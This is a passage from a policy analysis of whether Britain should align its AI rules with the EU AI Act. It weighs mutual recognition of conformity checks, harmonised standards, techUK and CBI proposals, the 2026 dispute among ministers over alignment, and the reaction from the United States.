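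The complaint that two sets of rules are expensive can be used to argue that Britain should pass no AI law at all. City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* reported in May 2026 that ministers feared alignment would undermine Britain's pro-innovation position, which they believed had attracted investment. Munchau (2026), in *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain's AI industry*, pointed out that British AI companies had raised €12.6 billion in the first half of the year, more than AI companies in the whole EU. This doesn't show that light regulation was the cause, because the investors who spoke to MPs also credited British talent and universities, and the EU's high-risk duties had not even started. Passing no British law would also leave the firm's cost of meeting EU rules in Munich unchanged.

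The *Alignment and Divergence Report* (2026), from the academic network UK in a Changing Europe (UKICE), observes that even a "nimbler" British regime creates administrative costs for businesses that serve both markets. This is an argument for copying the EU's law, since a single rulebook would spare exporters those costs. For AI, the saving would be small at present because there is so little British AI law to remove.

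Aligning British rules with the EU's would raise costs for firms that sell only in Britain. A firm that sells CV-screening software only in Manchester would take on the six additional tasks without gaining any customers. Suppose duplication costs an exporter a tenth of what full compliance would cost a domestic firm. Alignment would then save businesses money overall only if exporters outnumbered domestic firms by more than ten to one. Meyers thought Britain was probably right not to regulate everyone who designs or deploys AI, because many uses are local and companies can adapt them from country to country. The cost comparison leaves out the benefit to job applicants in Manchester, who would gain protections that applicants in Munich are due to get. A government might reasonably decide that those protections are worth the money, but its aim would then be to protect applicants, not to cut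 exporters' costs.

techUK's own conclusion is that the two sides should negotiate, and the politics have become friendlier to it. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reported that British and EU leaders plan a digital partnership for 2027 that could cover AI safety while preserving each side's regulatory autonomy. For the CV-screening firm, a deal on AI paperwork would save little today, since no British authority asks it for an AI file that the EU could accept. It would be worth more if a British regulator began to demand bias audits of its own.

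## Would mutual recognition or shared standards reduce the burden?

Mutual recognition would save money for only a minority of the British companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU, because the AI Act lets most of them check their own products. Shared technical standards would help more companies and need no treaty, but the European standards are late. Copying the Act into British law, which some ministers feared in 2026, would save exporters little. The government has so far agreed to follow EU rules only on food and carbon emissions.

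### What techUK proposed

In September 2026 techUK launched *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* in Brussels before officials from the EU institutions, the member states and the British government. According to MLex, techUK urged politicians to negotiate mutual-recognition agreements and to set up an "AI assurance partnership" between Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. It also warned that separate British and European sovereignty policies could shut UK firms out of EU digital infrastructure projects. MLex's summary doesn't make clear whether techUK wants the EU to recognise British checks or British rules. Recognising checks would be a modest technical deal, but recognising rules would require the EU to give up much of its control over what AI enters its market.

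The assurance partnership is easier to picture. The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that tests the most capable models, and the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that their mandates overlap. Its suggestions for joint work include keeping a common register of AI incidents and aligning how the two bodies measure a model's risks, so that each could accept the other's measurements. However, it advises against sharing especially sensitive findings or companies' proprietary information.

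A frontier model developer might then go through one set of tests instead of two. The obstacle is that the AI Office can demand access to a model, while the institute has depended on developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI safety. The EU might reasonably hesitate to rely on tests that a developer could have refused or restricted. The clause ministers tabled in October would largely remove that objection if it became law.

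None of this would help the firm that sells CV-screening software in Manchester and Munich, since neither body routinely inspects recruitment software. A partnership for ordinary products would have to involve the people who audit and certify them. techUK is well placed to propose one because it leads the industry advisory group of the government's AI assurance consortium, which brings together companies that build auditing tools and companies that buy AI.

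techUK's November report on the EU's cloud proposals was more specific. techUK wanted the EU to designate the UK a trusted third-country provider and to judge suppliers by technical security assurances instead of nationality. That is recognition of a different kind, for suppliers of cloud services rather than for checks on AI systems.

### Recognising checks

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body outside the EU can do the work of a "notified body" (an approved third-party assessor) if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or equivalent ones. Britain has no such agreement. It asked for a broad one in the 2020 trade talks, but the EU refused.

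The refusal was expensive for manufacturers. *UK exports to EU could have been £6.5 billion a year higher*, an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research think tank, estimates that a deal to prevent duplicate testing would have added £3.7 billion to £6.5 billion to annual goods exports between 2021 and 2024, with cars, electronics and pharmaceuticals gaining most. That figure does not carry over to AI, because the AI Act does not require outside assessment for most AI systems.

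| High-risk system | Who does the assessment | What recognition of British assessors would change |
|---|---|---|
| Software for recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams | The maker | Nothing |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The maker, or a notified body if the maker prefers | Little |
| Biometric system that does not, or for which no such standards exist | Usually a notified body | The maker could use a British assessor |
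| AI safety component in a medical device or similar product | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | The maker could use a British assessor, if the deal covered that product law too |

The CV-screening firm is in the first row, so it has no reason to hire an assessor, even if an agreement under Article 39 gave it more to choose from.

A medical software company would gain more from a deal, though perhaps less than it hopes. It would still need one outside assessment for the EU, even if a British body could carry it out. Britain accepts medical devices with the EU's CE mark, so the company can often use the same certificate at home. Some certifiers have also set up in the EU. BSI, Britain's national standards body, certifies devices for the EU through a Dutch subsidiary. A deal might shorten queues and bring some work back to Britain, but it would save the company a second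 assessment only if British regulators started to require their own.

A recognition agreement would also be hard to negotiate, because each side normally waives a check of its own and Britain has no general AI check to waive. A German company can already sell recruitment software in Manchester without one. Britain would have to offer something else, or include AI in a wider agreement on product testing of the kind IPPR wants.

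### Recognising rules

Britain's lack of an AI law matters less for a deal on checks, because a British assessor would be testing products against the EU's requirements, but it makes a deal on rules almost impossible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the British legal landscape "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. If the EU accepted compliance with British law as enough, the CV-screening firm could sell in Munich without a technical file or automatic logs, while a competitor based in Munich would need both. EU governments seem unlikely to agree to that.

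Ignacio García Bercero, a former director in the European Commission's trade department, gave evidence to the House of Lords European Affairs Committee in April 2026. He said he saw "zero possibility" of the EU accepting equivalence or mutual recognition in place of dynamic alignment from a country that wanted to be part of the single market in a given area. He added that other kinds of trade agreement exist. The EU has agreements on checks with countries such as Japan and Canada, which do not follow EU law as it changes, so his answer does not rule out an Article 39 deal for Britain. However, IPPR wants even the agreement it proposes on product testing to rest on dynamic alignment, which suggests that sympathetic analysts expect the EU to ask more of Britain than it asked of Japan.

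### The CBI's case for standards

The CBI had hoped to avoid this sort of negotiation. In its 2023 response to the white paper, it argued that voluntary standards written by industry could work across borders and spare firms the "complicated adequacy systems" found in data protection. Under those systems, the EU alone decides whether another country's privacy law is good enough for personal data to flow there freely, and it can reverse that decision. A company can meet a technical standard without the EU having to assess UK law.

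To see how far the argument holds for AI, it helps to follow a standard into EU law:

1. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI.
2. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopt it, adapt it or write their own, in answer to a request from the European Commission.
3. The Commission checks the European standard against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
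4. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity. The authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not.

The CBI was right about the last step, because the presumption of conformity attaches to the product. A UK firm therefore gets it on the same terms as an EU firm, without a treaty or an EU assessment of British law. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, as the CBI wanted, although a company that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance another way.

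The argument is weaker at the start of the process, because an international standard has no legal effect under the Act until the EU adopts it. ISO/IEC 42001 deals mostly with a company's internal management, while the Act deals with the risks a particular product poses to people. The European committee therefore drafted a separate standard for the Act's quality-management duty. A British company with an ISO certificate has done useful preparation for EU compliance but still has more to do.

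British experts help to write the European AI standards through BSI, the UK's national standards body. BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, as both are associations of national standards bodies and separate from the EU. It probably has less say over whether the standards are adopted, because since 2022 EU law has reserved that decision, for standards requested by the Commission, to national bodies from the EU and other European Economic Area countries. Membership also requires BSI to publish each European standard as a British one and to withdraw any British standard that conflicts with it.

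British companies will therefore receive the same documents as their EU competitors, whatever ministers decide about alignment. If the Information Commissioner or the equality commission later asked for bias tests, either could accept tests done to the European standard. This is the easiest form of interoperability, and Britain could adopt it alone. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, includes harmonised AI standards and closer links between institutions in its proposed agenda for UK–EU cooperation.

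With a standard, the CV-screening firm would still have to keep its logs and build its quality system. The main benefit is that it would know what counts as a sufficient bias test and could stop paying a lawyer for an opinion. A biometrics company could save more, because following the standards in full allows it to assess its own compliance. A finished standard would reduce that company's burden more than a recognition agreement would.

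All of these savings depend on standards that are behind schedule. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them finished by April 2025. The draft standard on quality management went out for public comment only in October 2025, and the shortage of standards was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The CBI's warning against making immature standards compulsory looks sensible in hindsight, but its hope that standards would make compliance simple has not yet been met.

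The CBI also wanted compatibility beyond Europe. It wanted the risk frameworks for British regulators to match the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it looked to the G7 to make national policies interoperable. A company that sells mainly to the United States may care more about matching the American framework than about any standard CEN produces.

### The 2026 dispute over alignment

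Alignment with EU AI rules became contentious in the spring of 2026, although it is not clear that anyone in government had proposed it. In April the press obtained a plan for legislation that would let ministers adopt EU laws without full parliamentary approval, as part of a move towards something like a single market with the EU. Technology ministers began briefing the press against it. Chandler (2026), in *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules*, summarised their complaints as reported by the *Financial Times*. They mainly feared that Britain would end up with the EU's AI rules. They also worried about "Made in Europe" procurement rules, although the main bill on that agenda, then in draft, excluded AI.

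These views came from ministers and unnamed officials, not from the industry bodies. techUK has asked for recognition and partnership. In 2022 it said Britain need not "copy and paste" foreign rules, which suggests it has little interest in adopting the AI Act wholesale. It had lobbied for a UK–EU digital partnership for months before July 2025, when the two sides announced a dialogue between senior officials. The Startup Coalition's executive director has called the Act an anchor on startups, so the group would presumably oppose importing it, but this does not show whether it would welcome a deal on checks or standards.

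The CBI has come closest to endorsing alignment, but on other subjects. John Foster, its chief policy and campaigns officer, told the European Affairs Committee, where he appeared alongside García Bercero, that CBI members strongly supported three proposed agreements with the EU, on food and plant health, emissions trading and electricity. AI did not come up. He judged the agreements by whether they reduced duplication in practice, and he wanted any wider alignment to be "targeted" and "evidence-led". He also asked for early British influence in Brussels, including direct contact between regulators, and for firms affected by the food deal to have 18 to 24 months to adjust.

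By Foster's own test, the case for aligning AI rules is weak for now, since there is little duplication to remove.

William Bain of the British Chambers of Commerce gave the same hearing early results from a survey of more than 600 members. In the survey, 56% of exporters thought following EU rules by default would help their business to trade more, compared with 33% of non-exporters. The question covered EU regulation in general and the respondents were all Chambers members, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI companies think. But the gap is consistent with exporters getting most of the benefit of alignment while purely domestic firms share the cost.

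Jones (2026), in *UK and EU agree food, youth mobility and emissions deals at summit*, reported that the November summit produced agreements on food, emissions and youth mobility, and that the government promised not to seek a return to the single market or customs union during this Parliament. On AI, the leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation and to launch the digital partnership early in 2027, according to Edwicker (2026), in *FAQ*, a guide from the campaign group Best for Britain. This gives techUK a forum in which to raise its proposals, but for now it has no commitment to any of them.

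The government introduced the European Partnership Bill on 26 November, and it had only had its first reading when UK Parliament last updated the bill's page that day. The bill would let ministers give effect to EU laws that a "partnership treaty" requires Britain to follow, including later amendments. It names two such treaties, one on food and one on emissions trading, and clause 11 sets out a process for designating more. The technology ministers' fear therefore had some basis, but the bill could be used to bring in the AI Act only if Britain first signed a treaty with the EU that required it.

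### Rules without a vote, and the American reaction

Under dynamic alignment, Britain would have no vote on the EU rules it had to follow. García Bercero pointed out that countries which align dynamically still get a "decision-shaping role", meaning the EU consults them on new laws. He also expected the EU to seek money from Britain for poorer member states, as it does from Switzerland and Norway.

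Keeping British law aligned with EU law takes work. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment* (2026) reports evidence that the food agreement alone might bring at least 780 pieces of EU law a year within its scope. AI would surely produce fewer, but the timing can be awkward. The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties had been due to apply. If Britain had copied the original Act, including its dates, without a power to follow amendments, Parliament would have had to change the British date in those six days, in the middle of summer, or British firms would have faced the duties well before their EU competitors. Dynamic alignment avoids this problem, but Britain would give up control over the date.

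Relations with the United States are the other difficulty. An official quoted by City AM feared that Britain would lose its "freedom to flex" between Brussels and the United States. Foster and Bain were relaxed about American reactions when they discussed food and emissions with the peers, but Bain thought American objections were more likely in other areas, such as digital services taxes. Their reassurance does not extend to AI rules, which would apply directly to American technology companies.

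Britain and the United States were already at odds over technology. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reported in October that talks on the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal had restarted but remained stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and that the United States was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Neither dispute is about AI regulation, so one can only guess how Washington would respond to a British copy of the AI Act. The deal's original memorandum also provided for the two countries to align AI policy and develop AI standards together. British experts could take that work into ISO and IEC, where Americans and Europeans both take part, with less risk of a dispute with Washington than if Parliament adopted the EU's law.
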